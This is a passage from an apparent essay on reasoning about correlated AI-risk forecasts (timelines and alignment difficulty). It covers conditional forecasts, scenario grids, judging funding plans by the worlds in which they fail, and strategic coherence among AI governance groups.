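Assuming that linked events always happen together is just as wrong. In the two-world example, this assumption puts the probability of all three bad events at 0.5, which is nearly twice the true figure and proportionally about as large an error as assuming independence. One or two of the events happen in 48% of cases, and someone who plans only for all or none of them has no plan for those cases.

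The link also disappears for anyone who already knows which kind of world we are in, as it did for the voters in the election example who were sure of a downturn. So a researcher who has studied alignment directly may be right not to revise their view of misalignment risk when they hear news about timelines.

In debate, the package error leads people to hear a claim about one question as a claim about another. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate concerns only timelines. They expected "stunning advancements in AI" over the following 20 years and thought transformative AGI much more likely after 2043. A reader who took their paper as reassurance about misalignment would be adding their own conclusion. Similarly, a person who says that AGI may arrive in 2028 can seem to be predicting doom, although early dates correlated only weakly with high risk estimates at the February 2026 summit.

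A claim about danger can likewise be mistaken for a claim about dates. Discussing Bentham's Bulldog's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, Harms stresses that the book's title is conditional. Yudkowsky and Soares consider it "an easy call" that superintelligence built with modern methods would kill everyone, but they don't say the same about whether humanity will build it soon, and they hope governments will prevent it. Harms also objects to counting a possible global ban as a reason for a low probability of doom, since that mixes a forecast about governments with one about technology. A person could agree with Yudkowsky about everything technical and still report a low probability of doom because they expect a ban.

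People who infer policy views from risk estimates will also misjudge Bentham's Bulldog. The blogger puts the chance of catastrophe at 2.6%, far below what most people at MIRI would say, but calls it insane to accept such a risk and urges readers to work on alignment. Bates compares his own estimate of 1.6% to a bone-marrow donor's chance of dying in the operation, a risk he would think very hard about accepting.

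The package error also makes evidence harder to accept. Someone who opposes a halt in AI development, but believes that short timelines would commit them to one, has a motive to reject good evidence that timelines are short. Separating the two questions lets them accept the evidence and keep arguing against a halt.

### Asking for conditional forecasts

The most direct remedy is to ask people what they would believe if another event happened. In the two-world example, a forecaster should give hard alignment a probability of 0.68 if AGI arrives soon and 0.32 if it doesn't. An interviewer can check that the two probabilities average to the original 0.5. Lifland's table of risk by arrival date is a conditional forecast, and the Forecasting Research Institute used conditional questions to calculate the value of information for its two camps.

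A complete forecast soon becomes unmanageable as events are added. Three yes-or-no events require seven probabilities, and ten require 1,023. Assuming a common cause, such as whether the world is dangerous, reduces the number for ten events to 21: the probability that the world is dangerous, and the probability of each event if it is and if it isn't. However, the real future may not divide into two kinds, and the forecaster may have chosen the wrong common cause.

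People also find it hard to imagine the condition properly, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders found with Taiwan. Asking forecasters for reasons as well as numbers can reveal this. If their reasons still describe the world as it is today, they probably haven't imagined the condition at all.

### Building joint scenarios

Scenario planning describes whole combinations of events, which makes the condition more vivid. Katzke recommends it partly because forecasters have had trouble with AI; one analysis found that predictions in a 2019 AI tournament on Metaculus only narrowly beat chance. A planner chooses a few important variables, combines their values and asks how a strategy would perform in each case. One of Katzke's examples has nine scenarios, which combine three timelines for AGI (about five years, about 20 years or not in the foreseeable future) with three levels of difficulty in making it safe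 (easy, moderately difficult or extremely hard).

This avoids changing one assumption at a time, but Katzke thinks people can reason through only about four to six variables this way. Clarke and colleagues handled 26 by mapping how they influence one another and the risk of catastrophe. Such a map can show what a policy would change, but its makers have to get many connections right, and Katzke doubts that a simple diagram can capture something so complex and unprecedented.

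*Musings on scenario forecasting and AI* also recommends that forecasters make every detail of a scenario consistent with the others and with the current state of the world, and follow the rules of probability rather than the habits of fiction. This is hard because each added detail makes a story more convincing but less likely to come true. Katzke's grid of nine scenarios was supposed to keep people from assuming that timing and difficulty are independent, but it doesn't give the probability of each scenario. Someone who treats all nine as equally likely has still made that assumption.

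### Judging plans by where they fail

A funder can check which worlds each plan fails in and whether the other plans fail there too. Suppose the funder with three plans replaces one with preparations for an emergency shutdown of AI development. These have a 60% chance of working in a dangerous world and no chance in a forgiving one, where nobody would be alarmed enough to use them. Their overall chance of success is 30%, down from 50% for the plan they replace. But the chance that at least one plan works rises from 74% to 85%, because the preparations can work in the dangerous world, where the other plans tend to fail.

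Bates draws a similar lesson from his results, and it doesn't depend on the disputed 1.6%. He advises funders to have at least two strategies, one for a high-risk world and one for a low-risk world, rather than prepare for an average level of risk. He also advises them to spend more on finding out which world they are in. They might give up much of AGI's economic benefit for safety in a high-risk world, and treat AGI risk more like the risk of a natural pandemic in a low-risk one.

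One of his critics showed that this can go wrong if people can change which kind of world they end up in. Suppose there is a three-quarters chance that alignment is hopeless. If the technology itself makes it hopeless, work on safety may achieve little. But if alignment would fail because small developers without safety teams could build AGI, a policy that keeps AGI in the hands of careful developers would make the hopeless world less likely. Planners therefore need to identify what they can influence before they divide the future into worlds.

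### Several plans without a consensus

Maas distinguishes three things that people working on AI governance might want. *Strategic clarity* means understanding the technology and the politics in enough detail to reach a definite course of action. *Strategic consensus* means that almost everyone shares a course of action. *Strategic coherence* requires only that different groups' efforts don't seriously undermine one another.

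Consensus would prevent conflict between groups, but if they all adopt one plan, they will all fail in the same scenarios. Maas thinks a mixture of approaches could be acceptable, or even better, if each group is clear about its reasoning and the groups remain coherent. Work that helps under many visions, such as better security at AI developers, fits easily into this mixture.

Pursuing two strategies at once can lower the chance of success if one undermines the other. Suppose a dangerous world and a forgiving one are equally likely, and a treaty has a 20% chance of succeeding in the first and an 80% chance in the second, or 50% overall. A separate national project has a 30% chance of succeeding in the dangerous world and doesn't help in the forgiving one. If the two don't interfere, pursuing both raises the chance of success to 62%. But if the national project frightens rivals and halves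 the treaty's chances, pursuing both lowers it to 38.5%, compared with 50% for the treaty alone.

Some conflicts are less obvious. Maas points out that some groups want to talk openly to policymakers about AGI while others would rather avoid the subject, and that siding with one powerful actor can spoil someone else's attempt to build a coalition. Groups can avoid such clashes without settling their disagreements about timelines and risk, but they have to tell one another what they are planning.
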